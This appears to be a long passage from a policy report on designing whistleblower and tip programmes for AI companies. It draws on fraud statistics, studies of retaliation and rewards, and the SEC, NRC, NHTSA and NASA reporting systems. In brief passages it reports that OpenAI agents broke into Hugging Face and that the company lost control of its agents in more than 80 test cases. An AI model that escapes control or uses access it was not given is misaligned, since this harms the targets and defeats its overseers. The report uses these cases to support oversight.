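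Precise demands for documents create a similar problem. If an official had subpoenaed the record of OpenAI's alert of 27 June, the company would have realized that one of the few people who knew about the alert had probably talked. The official could have hidden the source by asking for every alert from June, but OpenAI could have contested such a broad demand more easily.

### Where AI does not fit the models

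Beri and Baker know of only one other paper devoted to designing whistleblower policy for AI, Henry Wu's *AI Whistleblowers* (2025), which they describe as more theoretical than their own. They use Givati's models to support rewards for AI staff. Those models assume that a company has broken a law and that someone can prove it.

Many of the most serious AI risks are still legal, as Sayidali and colleagues note, so there may be no breach to prove. Without a violation, there is usually no fine from which to pay a reward, and officials are less likely to be able to act. If the chance of action in the table fell from 30 to 10 per cent, the engineer would stay silent even if she were certain of the danger, because her expected cost of $180,000 would exceed her expected benefit of $100,000.

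A government could instead pay a fixed sum for useful information, even if no one had broken the law. Officials would then need another way to decide which tips deserved payment. The models fit better where the law turns a company's own promises into duties, as SB 53 does for large developers' safety frameworks, because an engineer can show that the company skipped a test without proving that the AI model would have hurt anyone.

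Many AI warnings also concern probabilities. Suppose ten engineers at different companies each correctly report a 5 per cent chance of a disaster, and the risks are independent. The chance that no company has a disaster is about 60 per cent, and in that case all ten engineers would look wrong. An authority that paid only for warnings followed by harm would usually pay none of them. It would also have trouble learning whose judgement to trust.

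An official can reduce this problem by separating the facts in a tip from the forecast. The engineer in the invented case could be 99 per cent sure that nobody ran the test but think there was only a 2 per cent chance that the model would help someone make a weapon. The official can check the company's records to see whether the test was run and, if it wasn't, ask the company to run it without having to agree with her forecast.

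When experts honestly disagree about a danger, it is harder to discourage false reports without discouraging true ones. Spagnolo, Buccirossi and Immordino, in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, argue that a reward programme needs larger rewards and tougher penalties for fraudulent reports when the risk of retaliation is severe, and that such programmes don't work where courts are too inaccurate. A court may be able to tell whether an engineer invented a test result, but it would have much more trouble deciding whether she exaggerated a danger on which experts disagree. Fear of a penalty could therefore silence people who are honestly unsure.

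Disagreement also affects how much an official can learn from a single report. Suppose a model is safe, but each of 20 employees independently has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly considering it dangerous enough to report. The authority then has about a 64 per cent chance of receiving at least one false alarm, compared with 23 per cent if there are only five employees. A larger group is more likely to report a real danger, but also more likely to include someone who is unusually worried. To find out whether the other 19 disagree, an official would have to question them, which could reveal to the company that someone had sent a tip.

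## Statistics and experiments on tips from employees

Researchers have measured some of what the models assume, such as how many cases of wrongdoing employees expose and how much retaliation and rewards affect their willingness to report. Most of this research concerns fraud, because fraud is illegal and usually leaves records, so investigators can count the cases. These counts can show who exposed the frauds, but to learn why people report, researchers have to compare similar groups whose risks or rewards differ.

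### How organisations discover fraud

Since 1996, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, has studied how frauds come to light. For *Occupational Fraud 2026*, it asked examiners to each describe the largest occupational fraud they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Occupational fraud is fraud that people commit against the organisation they work for. The ACFE received 10,276 responses and could use 2,402 of them, from 143 countries and territories.

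| How the organisation first detected the fraud | Share of cases | Typical (median) duration by then |
|---|---|---|
| Tip | 43% | 12 months |
| Internal audit | 15% | 12 months |
| Management review | 13% | 12 months |
| Document examination | 5% | 12 months |
| Account reconciliation | 5% | 8 months |
| Automated monitoring of transactions or data | 3% | 7 months |
| Surveillance or other monitoring | 2% | 6 months |
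| External audit | 2% | 18 months |
| Notification by law enforcement | 2% | 24 months |

Tips exposed nearly three times as many frauds as internal audits did, but didn't expose them any sooner. Automated monitoring detected fraud faster, though it may mainly catch simple schemes that quickly show up in the accounts. The survey is therefore better evidence that people report a lot of fraud than that they report it early. It also can't show when an auditor would have found the frauds that people reported, so it can't be used to calculate how much lead time the tips gave.

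The ACFE counts internal reports as tips. People who told someone directly, rather than using a hotline or another formal channel, most often told their supervisor (32 per cent). Employees sent 55 per cent of all tips, customers 21 per cent and suppliers 11 per cent, while 14 per cent were anonymous. Tips from employees therefore exposed roughly 24 per cent of all frauds, and some of the anonymous tips probably came from employees too.

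In 46 per cent of fraud cases, the organisation did not refer the matter to law enforcement, and 35 per cent of those organisations gave fear of bad publicity as a reason.

Even so, most organisations want to hear about occupational fraud, because they are its victims. An employee who reports a colleague for stealing helps the company, whereas an engineer who reports a skipped safety test may delay a profitable launch. The closest parallel in the survey is fraud by owners and executives, which typically lasted 23 months, compared with 14 months for fraud by managers and eight for fraud by other employees. Staff may be afraid to report the people in charge, but executives may also be better at hiding fraud, and the survey can't separate the two explanations.

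Formal reporting channels seem to help organisations end fraud sooner. The typical fraud lasted 11 months at organisations with a hotline or something similar, and 17 months at those without. The gap was also six months in *Occupational Fraud 2022* (2022). However, organisations with hotlines may also have better auditors and accounting systems, which these comparisons do not account for.

Examiners could describe only frauds that someone had discovered, so the figure of 43 per cent does not measure how likely an insider is to report. If 400 of 1,000 frauds come to light and tips expose 43 per cent of those, tips have exposed 172 frauds, or 17 per cent of the total. Insiders may have known about many of the 600 undiscovered frauds and said nothing.

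The share for tips has been stable, at 42 per cent in the 2022 edition and 43 per cent in both *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024) and the latest edition. AI policy papers sometimes quote a comparison of 40 per cent with 16.5 per cent, but none of these three editions gives 40 per cent for tips.

### Who exposed fraud at large companies

Companies also commit fraud themselves, usually against investors or customers, and their leaders may not want to hear about it. Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined such cases in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010). They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004. They kept only those against American companies with at least $750 million in assets, and removed suits that were dismissed or settled for less than $3 million. That left 216 cases of alleged fraud. For each one, they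 read about 800 news articles to find out who first brought it to light.

In 64 of the cases the company's leadership revealed the problem, often after a change of management or a financial crisis. Employees exposed 17 per cent of the other 152, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed 14.5 per cent, the media and industry regulators 13 per cent each, and auditors 10.5 per cent. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, exposed only 7 per cent. In a 2007 draft of the study the figures are 19 per cent for employees and 14 per cent for auditors, so sources that cite the study give different numbers.

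The SEC's low share supports the idea that a regulator needs outside help. But employees revealed fewer than one-fifth of the 152 frauds. When the researchers gave more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements, the media had the largest share, at about 24 per cent.

The researchers looked for whoever had started the chain of events, who is not always the person the press calls the whistleblower. For Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, they credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee who became famous for speaking up. An insider who supplies details after a scandal has begun may help investigators a great deal but gives them no early warning. However, if an employee secretly tipped off a journalist, the study may credit the journalist, which would make the figure for employees too low.

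Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in healthcare but only 14 per cent in other industries. Dyck and colleagues attribute the difference to the False Claims Act, which gives informants 15 to 30 per cent of the money the government recovers and so matters most where the government is a large customer. Two people in the sample received $35 million each, and a third received $70 million.

The researchers tested other explanations. Healthcare had a smaller share of frivolous lawsuits than other industries, which suggests that the prospect of a reward did not attract many baseless claims. The difference between industries also remained after they controlled for regulation and the number of management layers in a typical company. But the percentages imply that the sample contained only about 20 healthcare frauds, so the result depends on perhaps eight cases.

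The study also covers the reforms after Enron's collapse. After a new standard in October 2002 gave auditors more responsibility for detecting fraud, the share of frauds they exposed rose from 6 to 24 per cent. The SEC's share rose from 5 to 10 per cent. The researchers found no evidence that new legal protection for employees had any effect. This is a reason to think that giving outside evaluators of AI a clear duty to look for dangers could achieve more than banning retaliation. But the data end in 2004, and employees may have needed more than two years to learn about the protection and trust it.

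The 27 cases that employees exposed show why employees might have been cautious. The employee stayed anonymous in 37 per cent of these cases. Among those who gave their names, 82 per cent said the company had dismissed them, pushed them to resign or significantly changed their duties.

The sample leaves out frauds that nobody discovered and those that companies corrected after an internal report, before any shareholder had a reason to sue.

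### What officials and managers do with better information

An insider can also help an authority that already suspects something. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) compared American enforcement actions over false financial reports that involved a whistleblower with those that did not. When an employee had come forward, regulators began proceedings sooner, companies paid higher penalties, and guilty executives received longer prison sentences.

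An earlier version, *The Impact of Whistleblowers on Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, covered 1,133 companies that faced enforcement between 1978 and 2012, of which 145 had at least one whistleblower, according to the law firm Scarinci Hollenbeck. Compliance Week's *Study whistleblowers are even more costly than you thought* reports that whistleblowers' help increased penalties by 30 per cent and nearly doubled prison sentences. According to a summary at JD Supra, investigation and enforcement took ten months longer on average with a whistleblower, perhaps because officials had more information to check.

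Officials may start investigating sooner and also take longer to finish. For preventing harm, when they start matters more than when they finish, as long as they can stop the dangerous conduct before they have proved their case.

Insiders may be more likely to report the worst frauds, which would have brought heavy penalties anyway. Call and colleagues reduced this problem by controlling for differences such as the number and type of violations, but they could not assign whistleblowers to cases at random. The sample also included only cases that ended in enforcement, so the results don't cover tips that officials ignored or could not prove.

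In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. The data came from NAVEX Global, which sells hotlines and online reporting systems (Ethical Systems, *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*).

Companies with more internal reports faced fewer government fines and lawsuits and paid smaller amounts, according to a study summarized in U4's *Responses to common challenges encountered when establishing internal whistleblowing mechanisms*. In a 2018 post about the study, Stubben and Welch conclude that many reports are a sign that managers are trying to deal with problems before they grow into lawsuits.

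The reports may not be the cause. Managers who encourage staff to speak up may also keep better records and break fewer rules. All the companies had also chosen to pay for a reporting system. The finding is still a useful warning for directors who receive SB 53's quarterly updates on internal concerns. If an update lists none, they could ask whether staff know about the channel and what happened to the last person who used it.

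### Testing the fear of retaliation

Employees who are afraid to report may also work for companies that behave worse, so the effect of fear is hard to isolate. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) addressed this by studying large increases in American unemployment benefits. When benefits rise, a worker who is dismissed for complaining loses less money, even if nothing has changed at the workplace.

After such increases in benefits, employees sent the safety regulator more complaints. The regulator also recorded more violations and imposed more penalties, which suggests that the higher benefits did not only make people more willing to complain about minor problems. The effect was concentrated in companies with poor employee relations, weak internal controls and weak monitoring, where retaliation seemed more likely.

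An earlier version, *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, uses the results to estimate that complaints would rise by 36.9 per cent if a law prevented whistleblowers from ever losing their jobs. The estimate goes well beyond what the researchers observed, since higher benefits make a dismissal less costly but do not prevent it.

In the earlier invented example, each person who knows of a danger has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it in any month, so five people have about a 45 per cent chance of producing at least one report within six months. If protection raised the monthly chance by the estimated 36.9 per cent, to about 2.7 per cent, the five would have about a 57 per cent chance. There would still be about a 43 per cent chance that nobody reported the danger.

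The main weakness of the design is that higher benefits could be linked to safety in other ways. For example, a government might raise benefits in a recession, when companies are also cutting their spending on safety. The researchers say they ruled out the possibility that the increases themselves caused more misconduct.

This result can be reconciled with the finding that new legal protection after Enron had no effect. A dismissed worker can collect unemployment benefits without proving retaliation, while someone who relies on a ban on retaliation may have to sue the employer, pay a lawyer and wait for a court to decide. Employees could reasonably respond to money they expect to receive and ignore a right they doubt they could enforce.

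Legal protection may also attract false reports, because an employee who expects to be dismissed for poor work could make a complaint to claim retaliation later. Higher unemployment benefits do not create this incentive, so the rise in proven violations does not show that a protection law would avoid false reports.

Employees also stay silent for reasons other than fear. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, write that employees often do not know about a regulator's programme, or are unsure whether officials would investigate. Regulators increasingly issue press releases to deal with both problems. New York made a similar attempt when it appealed to AI workers in September 2026. Such an appeal costs far less than changing the law.

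### Testing cash rewards

The False Claims Act also allows a stronger test of rewards than a comparison between healthcare and other industries. An informant files a lawsuit on the government's behalf, and the court keeps it secret while the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to join. The Act applies throughout the United States, but regional appeals courts can interpret it differently.

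*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) used three appeals-court decisions, from 1994, 2002 and 2007, that increased what informants in some regions could expect to earn. The 2002 decision, for example, allowed damages to exceed the amount in the original complaint, and informants receive a share of the total. The data covered 5,138 lawsuits filed between 1994 and 2012. The researchers compared the change in the affected courts with the change in other courts over the same years, so that a nationwide trend would not distort the result.

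After rewards increased, the affected courts received 6.9 per cent more lawsuits. The extra lawsuits did not seem to lower average quality. The Justice Department spent 36.5 per cent longer on its investigations, which the researchers see as a good sign because officials can reject a worthless claim quickly. The share of lawsuits that the department joined also rose by about 3 per cent, as did the share that ended in a settlement.

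Informants can sometimes choose where to file, so the researchers checked whether higher rewards had only moved lawsuits from one region to another. They found no fall in the number of lawsuits elsewhere. Lawsuits that the Justice Department had started without an informant changed much less, so the department's own behaviour is unlikely to explain the results.

Companies often object that rewards encourage employees to bypass their managers. Dey and colleagues read the court documents for 1,335 employee lawsuits and found no fall in the share in which employees had first reported internally. In total, 897 employees said they had told the company first. According to those employees, the company ignored about 60 per cent of the complaints, tried to cover up 10 per cent and opened an investigation into 6 per cent.

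These figures probably exaggerate how badly companies respond, since an employee whose company fixed the problem would have had little reason to sue. They do show why some employees report outside the company. Employees who reported internally mostly went to a supervisor or senior management, and used hotlines only 2 to 4 per cent of the time. One possible reason is that some hotlines are hard to use. Dey and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Eugene Soltes that found obstacles to reporting at 20 per cent of 250 companies, including wrong telephone numbers and websites that did not work.

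The study also followed up to 1,168 informants and compared them with colleagues of similar age and position at the same company. The informants' incomes were 7 to 9 per cent lower, or about $5,500 to $6,500 a year, even ten years after filing. Their expected reward was about $140,000, enough on average to make up for the loss. But fewer than 30 per cent of the lawsuits with court documents ended in a settlement, and successful informants waited about four years for their money.

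The measure of income is also weak, because the researchers could not see the informants' pay and used the median income of each informant's neighbourhood instead. An engineer whose salary fell by half but who stayed in the same house would show no loss of income.

### Does payment weaken moral motives?

One objection to rewards is that someone who would report a danger out of duty may hesitate if others could think they did it for the money. This effect, called crowding out, could mean that a reward attracts some people while deterring others who would have reported without one.

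An experiment can test this by offering a payment to only some participants and comparing how many in each group report. Dey and colleagues cite two studies in which incentives made people more willing to report wrongdoing. Xu and Ziegenfuss (2008) studied internal auditors who received incentives from their employers, and Pope and Lee (2013) studied MBA students. Neither result suggests that crowding out outweighs the attraction of money. But a student in a study does not risk a career or face angry colleagues, so these experiments show the direction of an effect more reliably than its size.

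The False Claims Act lawsuits, which involve real careers, also suggest that larger rewards do not put off more people than they attract. If they did, the number of lawsuits would have fallen. But the three court decisions only increased rewards that already existed. People who found payment distasteful might have stayed away before the increase too, so the comparison cannot show how many people a first reward would put off. An AI reward programme would be introducing a first reward, so it would face this uncertainty.

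Moral and financial motives can also matter at different times. Dey and colleagues describe a small study by Kesselheim and others (2010), in which nearly all the insiders had first tried to fix the problem inside the company. Only a few had intended to sue, and most went to court because of how the company responded. In the invented case of the skipped test, concern alone might lead the engineer to tell her manager on 12 March. A reward would be more likely to matter on 22 March, when she learned that the launch would go ahead and had to decide whether to risk her job.

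### What carries over to AI companies

The direction of these effects probably carries over to AI better than their size. Like other employees, AI engineers can lose their jobs and their colleagues' goodwill for reporting. But unemployment benefits would replace very little of a top researcher's income and none of the shares they might forfeit. A $140,000 reward is nearly three years' pay for a typical American employee, but it would mean much less to someone a rival would offer millions to hire.

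The delays matter more for AI than for most fraud. According to the ACFE, the typical fraud cost its victim $9,400 a month. Frauds caught within six months typically cost $40,000, while those that lasted more than five years cost over $1.1 million. A tip after a year can therefore still prevent most of the damage from a long fraud. An AI accident may do its damage within days. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face 46 days after the first known sighting of their messages, so a tip that took 12 months, as is typical for fraud, would have arrived more than ten months too late. Even a prompt tip would not have prevented the break-in if the investigation had taken 409 days, the average under the False Claims Act.

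Fraud is also easier to prove than a danger that breaks no law, since an investigator can compare an invoice with a delivery. The studies of workplace-safety complaints are the closest match to AI risk reporting, because the complaints concern physical danger and an inspector can check for a missing machine guard before anyone is hurt, much as an official could check for a missing AI test.

Researchers who study fraud can begin with a list of lawsuits or enforcement actions. There is no public list of the times an AI company took a serious risk, so nobody can calculate how many of them insiders reported. California may have the beginnings of one, because OpenAI has reported to the state more than 80 cases in which it lost control of its agents during testing. Officials could ask who first noticed each case, when, and whether that person told anyone. They could then calculate how often staff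 knew about a problem before the company's leaders did, and how many days an early tip would have gained. The list would leave out incidents that nobody noticed, but it would include cases that harmed no one, which studies based on lawsuits usually miss.

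## What the records of tip programmes show about sorting and checking

An AI authority would have to sort true tips from false ones, often before a launch. Several American agencies already do this in finance, nuclear power and transport, and some publish figures on the tips they receive and what they find. The SEC's figures are quoted most often and are easy to misread.

### Why few rewards do not mean few true tips

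The SEC received about 24,980 whistleblower tips in fiscal 2024, according to the law firm Phillips & Cohen. It rewarded 47 people that year, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024). In fiscal 2025, it received about 27,000 tips and rewarded 48 people, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). That is roughly one person rewarded for every 530 tips in the first year and every 560 in the second.

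The other tips were not necessarily false. The SEC pays only for original information, given voluntarily, that leads to a successful case with penalties of more than $1 million. A true tip earns nothing if the fraud is small or the investigators never use it. In one case from fiscal 2025, an informant identified witnesses and documents and saved the staff a lot of time, but received no money because the SEC had not collected any from the wrongdoer.

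Tips and rewards in a given year also mostly come from different cases. An investigation can take years, so many of the 48 people probably wrote to the SEC long before 2025. Two people who report a fraud together count as two, and one person who receives awards in two orders also counts twice.

The number of tips depends on what is counted. Two individuals sent about 12,000 of the tips in fiscal 2025 and more than 14,000 the year before. Without their tips, the SEC received about 15,000 in 2025 and fewer than 11,000 in 2024, a rise of more than a third, while the official total rose by 8 per cent. Phillips & Cohen's *SEC Announces 2025 Enforcement Results* gives a broader count of 53,753 for fiscal 2025, which includes complaints and referrals of all kinds. Using that count would halve the share of rewarded people again.

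The SEC also rewards both early warnings and later help. In at least two of the four cases that it highlights for 2025, informants assisted an existing investigation. In another, a tip led the SEC to open an investigation and helped stop an ongoing fraud. The SEC tries to encourage prompt reporting, and that year it reduced eight awards because the informants had delayed unreasonably.

### Three programmes that deal with safety

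Safety agencies are a closer comparison for AI, because they may have to act before anyone is harmed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects American reactors, fuel plants and other users of nuclear material. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates car safety. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) collects confidential reports from people who work in aviation. NASA runs it, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for it and can fine pilots and take away their licences.

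| | NRC allegations | NHTSA whistleblowers | ASRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it accepts | Any claim of impropriety or inadequacy in regulated nuclear work | Vehicle defects and breaches of safety or reporting rules that are likely to cause death or serious injury | Unsafe events and hazards, including the reporter's own mistakes |
| What it promises | To keep names confidential, with listed exceptions | Confidentiality, and 10 to 30 per cent of penalties if they exceed $1 million | To remove names; the FAA limits its own penalties |
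| Volume | 261 allegations in 2024 | Unclear | More than 10,000 reports a month |
| Speed | First review normally within 30 days; most simple cases within six months | Unclear; first reward six years after the law | Reporter has ten days to qualify for protection |
| Result | A finding on each concern, and sometimes an inspection | Recalls, penalties and rewards | Safety alerts and a public database |

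NHTSA's programme most closely resembles the SEC's. Under the Motor Vehicle Safety Whistleblower Act of 2015, employees and contractors of carmakers, parts suppliers and dealers can earn a reward for original information. They generally have to report internally first if the company has a channel that protects them, unless they reasonably expect retaliation or believe the company already knows. NHTSA paid its first reward in 2021, in the Hyundai case. Requiring people to report to their employer first can get a defect fixed sooner, but it can also use up the time before a product launch.

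The NRC publishes much more about what it finds. Over five years it confirmed about 22 per cent of the concerns about reactors and 47 per cent of those about nuclear materials, according to the NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report Calendar Year 2024*. In 2024 the shares were 18 and 39 per cent, but some concerns were still open. These percentages measure the accuracy of reports far better than the SEC's rewards do, because the NRC tries to reach a conclusion about every concern.

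These figures still don't measure the share of insiders who were right, because companies also use the programme to report suspected wrongdoing by their own staff. Companies supplied 48 per cent of the wrongdoing concerns in 2024. A worker can also be right about the facts without the concern being confirmed. The NRC's internal rulebook, *Management of Allegations* (2024), covers cases in which the facts are true but do not amount to a safety problem or a breach. An AI authority with the same rule might record the skipped biological weapons test as unconfirmed, even if the engineer was right that nobody ran it.

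### What a cluster of tips can reveal

The NRC also tracks how many allegations come from each site. At Saint Lucie, a nuclear plant in Florida, workers and anonymous sources sent the NRC 20 allegations in 2024, up from four the year before. The median for an operating site was three. Inspectors interviewed about 75 people in the operations department and concluded that senior managers' behaviour had left most operators unwilling to raise nuclear safety concerns through their superiors. This unwillingness is a precursor, since a plant where operators keep quiet is more likely to have an accident.

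Six of the concerns from Saint Lucie that year were claims of retaliation, and the NRC confirmed none of them. An official who looked only at those six files would have seen nothing wrong. Inspectors used both the number and the subject of the tips to decide which department to visit. In the same inspection, 12 people from other departments said they felt free to raise concerns.

Inspectors using the same method also went to Quad Cities, a plant in Illinois, where allegations had risen from three to 11. They spoke to 179 people and found that staff could raise concerns without fear. A jump in tips is therefore a reason to look, but it can be a false alarm. The NRC allows for the size of the workforce. It looks more closely at a plant with one reactor only if allegations exceed 2.25 times the median, and at a plant with three reactors only if they exceed 4.5 times the median.

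By 2025 both plants were back to three allegations, according to the NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received*. The drop at Saint Lucie could mean that managers had improved or that workers had given up reporting concerns. Inspectors who returned in March 2025 interviewed 29 people and found no new problem, which makes it more likely that managers had improved.

### Reporting mistakes to NASA

When the FAA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in 1976, it asked NASA to run it because pilots would not trust a system run by the agency that could punish them, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* by AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. In exchange for reports, the FAA protects pilots from fines and action against their licences, according to NASA. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes, and to qualify a pilot must report within ten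 days of the event or of learning about it.

Suppose a pilot starts to turn onto the wrong runway at night because a sign has faded, but notices in time and stops. If the pilot has broken no rule, an agency that accepts only reports of breaches has no case to open. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) would take the report because it accepts reports of hazards as well as unsafe events, according to the *ASRS Program Briefing*.

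An analyst removes anything that could identify the pilot but keeps the details about the sign, and NASA can send an alert to whoever can replace it. If the pilot did enter the runway, that was a breach the pilot would normally have a reason to hide, but the FAA's protection gives pilots a reason to report it.

ASRS has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, according to its NASA newsletter, *CALLBACK*. General Aviation News' *More than 100000 NASA reports expected to be filed in 2023* (2023) projected about 243 alerts for that year, or roughly one for every 410 reports. Like the SEC's ratio, this one does not measure how many reports are true. According to NASA's *ASRS Database Online*, NASA does not verify the reports and leaves investigation to the proper authorities.

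An AI version could collect reports of agents that reached the internet without permission or of training runs that nobody monitored. The OpenAI staff who let the hacking test continue on 27 June could have described a puzzling alert without accusing anyone. But thousands of pilots fly similar routes, while only a few companies train frontier models, so removing the author's name from a report about an unusual run might not hide who wrote it. Pilots also fear the FAA, which can promise not to punish them, but AI staff mostly fear their employers, and a regulator cannot make that promise on an employer's behalf without a law behind it.

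### What a second report adds

Suppose an authority receives 200 tips, of which 10 are sound. An official reads each one and passes on 80 per cent of the sound tips and 10 per cent of the rest. That makes 8 sound tips and 19 others, 27 in all, so a tip that passes this first review has about a 30 per cent chance of being sound. The official has also rejected 2 sound tips without knowing it.

Odds make the calculation easier to extend. Before the review, the odds that a tip is sound are 10 to 190, or 1 to 19. A sound tip is eight times as likely to pass as an unsound one (80 per cent against 10), so the odds that a tip that passes is sound are 8 to 19. If a second person independently reports the same problem, and that report is equally strong evidence, the odds rise eightfold again to 64 to 19, which is about a 77 per cent chance that the problem is real.

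Two colleagues who repeat the same rumour do not have this effect. If both heard about a skipped test from the same engineer, and the engineer was looking in the wrong folder, both will be wrong. The second report would arrive whether or not the rumour was true, so the chance that it is true stays at 30 per cent. Many real cases lie in between. If a colleague would confirm 80 per cent of real problems but also repeat half of false rumours, the second report raises the chance only to about 40 per cent.

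An official therefore needs to ask how each person knows what they report. Two engineers who found the same test results folder empty are less independent than they seem, because a misplaced file would mislead both. A record from the computer that should have run the test would be better evidence than a third engineer's account of the folder.

The result also depends heavily on the share of tips that are sound. If that share were 22 per cent, like the NRC's for reactors, about 69 per cent of the tips that passed the same first review would be sound. If only two of the 200 were sound, the figure would be about 7 per cent. Nobody knows the share for AI, so a new authority should check a random sample of the tips it rejects to learn how many sound ones it has missed.

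Waiting for a second report can also be dangerous. If the authority acted only on problems that two independent people had reported, it would catch at most 6 or 7 of the 10 real ones, and fewer if some had only one witness. The authority would do better to start a quick check on a single credible tip and require stronger evidence before stopping a launch.

### Which AI tips an official can check

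A tip that a company is "reckless about biosecurity" gives an official almost nothing to check. The engineer in the invented case could instead name the model, the test that the safety policy required by 1 March, the folder that was empty on 5 March and the manager who confirmed the launch on 22 March. An official could then ask for the test results the day the tip arrived. But the same details can also help the company work out who sent the tip.

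| Detail in the tip | What an official can do with it | How it could expose the source |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Find the safety policy and published claims that apply | Few people may know the name of an unreleased model |
| Date and time | Compare the account with logs and legal deadlines | Work schedules show who was on duty |
| Test | Ask whether the company ran it and what it found | The testing team may have only a few members |
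| Document | Demand it by title and compare it with the public version | Access records show who opened it |
| Named decision | Ask who approved it and on what evidence | The company knows who attended the meeting |

The authority needs people who can use these details. At the NRC, whoever receives an allegation should pass it to a coordinator within five days. A review board then decides how serious each concern is and who will check it. The board includes a senior manager, the coordinator and someone from the responsible office, and it brings in investigators and lawyers if the case may involve deliberate wrongdoing. An AI authority would also need engineers who can read training records and tell whether a test failed or was never run.

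Staffing limits how fast such a system can work. One investigator who spent ten working days on each of the 27 tips in the example would need 270 working days, which is more than a year. Beri and Baker conclude that a whistleblower office for AI must have enough staff and money to sift tips, partly because handling tips well attracts more of them. The three people who receive reports at the EU AI Office could struggle if one incident at a large company brought in hundreds of messages.

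The NRC's ordinary timetable would be too slow for a product launch. Its *Backgrounder on Allegations* gives a goal of six months for most simple safety concerns. In the invented case, the engineer sent her tip on 26 March, so even a first review within 30 days could have taken place almost four weeks after the launch. When a danger is urgent, the NRC immediately asks the company to investigate and correct the problem. An AI authority would need a similar exception, with the launch date as one reason to use it.

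Reading a tip quickly is of little use unless the authority can demand records, order the company to preserve them, question staff and have someone test the model. The authority also needs a way to prevent harm. Kodama and Chen explain that SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation if a large developer breaks its own safety framework. Each fine would be at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's revenue, and officials would normally collect it long after the model's launch.

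### Asking questions without learning the name

Anonymity protects the source but can make a tip useless. In 2024 the NRC received an anonymous complaint that workers at Quad Cities were afraid to speak up, but the complaint was too vague to evaluate. The answer to one more question, such as which department the writer meant, might have been enough for the NRC to evaluate it.

A two-way inbox lets an official ask that question. According to the European Commission, sources can use the EU tool to attach documents, answer questions and follow their report's progress without giving a name. An official could ask where the engineer looked for the test results and whether a colleague had checked another folder. The answers could lead to a document that counts as an independent second report, although they would not count as one themselves.

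The NRC has a simpler method for anonymous callers. They can agree on a code number or phrase with the official, and use it to show they are the same person when they call again. This works only if the caller calls again, whereas an official can leave a question in an inbox at any time.

### How checking can expose the source

The easiest way to check a tip is often to ask the company, which has the records and can fix the fault. The NRC prefers to do this, but generally avoids it if the question would reveal the source, could damage an investigation or would go to the managers accused in the tip. It also tries to tell the source before it asks the company.

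When the company answers, NRC staff check at least part of the answer themselves. They may confirm that a document exists, look at recent inspections, ask further questions or inspect the site. If the company has interviewed its employees, it should explain how it chose the number of people and what it asked them. Under the same approach, an AI company that replied "we ran the test" would have to supply the results, and preferably the computer records behind them.

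The NRC can also hide a check among its routine work. It has inspectors based at nuclear plants and tells them about open allegations without naming the source. Its inspection reports discuss the problem without mentioning that anyone complained. AI regulators have no inspectors based at the companies, but they could ask every developer for the same test records at the same time, which would make it harder to guess where the tip came from. That would take longer and might lead to a legal dispute with each company.

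Any authority can promise sources only limited protection. The NRC warns sources that it may have to reveal their names for reasons including an urgent safety problem, a court order or an investigation of wrongdoing. If workers complain of retaliation, it gives their names to the employer because it cannot investigate otherwise. These investigations can take up to a year. By the end of April 2025, the NRC had not confirmed any of the retaliation complaints it received in 2024, although most of those that warranted investigation were still open. The NRC's investigators opened 90 cases of all kinds in fiscal 2025, 9 per cent more than the year before, but closed 98, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Investigations Are on the Rise* (2026).

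If an AI authority explained such limits before the engineer sent any details, she could at least decide which of them to include.

### What is public about AI tips so far

Outsiders cannot yet compare the new AI channels with these older programmes. The European Commission's page for its tool does not include a count of reports, and California does not have to produce its first figures until 2027.

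Beginning on 1 January 2027, SB 53 requires the Attorney General to report anonymised totals each year for the tips from covered employees that the office has reviewed. The Office of Emergency Services must do the same for critical safety incidents. Both reports go to the legislature and the governor, so the public should normally be able to read them. They must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, public safety or an employee's confidentiality.

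Under this wording, the totals may omit a report from a training engineer who is not a covered employee and reports under California's general whistleblower law. They will also omit tips that nobody has reviewed, so a low number could mean that staff sent few warnings or that officials had not read them.

The NRC publishes separate monthly lists of the allegations it has received, those still open, those it has confirmed and those that led to regulatory action. California could do the same without describing individual cases. If it also recorded whether officials already knew of the problem when the tip arrived, it could begin to measure how often insiders give early warning.

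## Case histories from other safety-critical industries

AI authorities have published no figures on the tips they receive, but dated memos, court papers and testimony document accidents and near misses in older industries. These records show how long before the event a warning came and who had the warning during that time.

### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

Beri and Baker drew their 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one from Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, an American non-profit. They spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, using interviews and news coverage to fill in 58 fields about the person, the organisation and the report. They left a field empty when the sources were unclear, so some of their results are ranges.

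At least 90 per cent of the 30 whistleblowers were insiders, and at least 67 per cent first reported the wrongdoing within a year of discovering it. Half reported internally first, but at least 83 per cent had gone outside their organisation by their last report, so at least ten switched from internal to external reporting. Between 57 and 67 per cent suffered retaliation.

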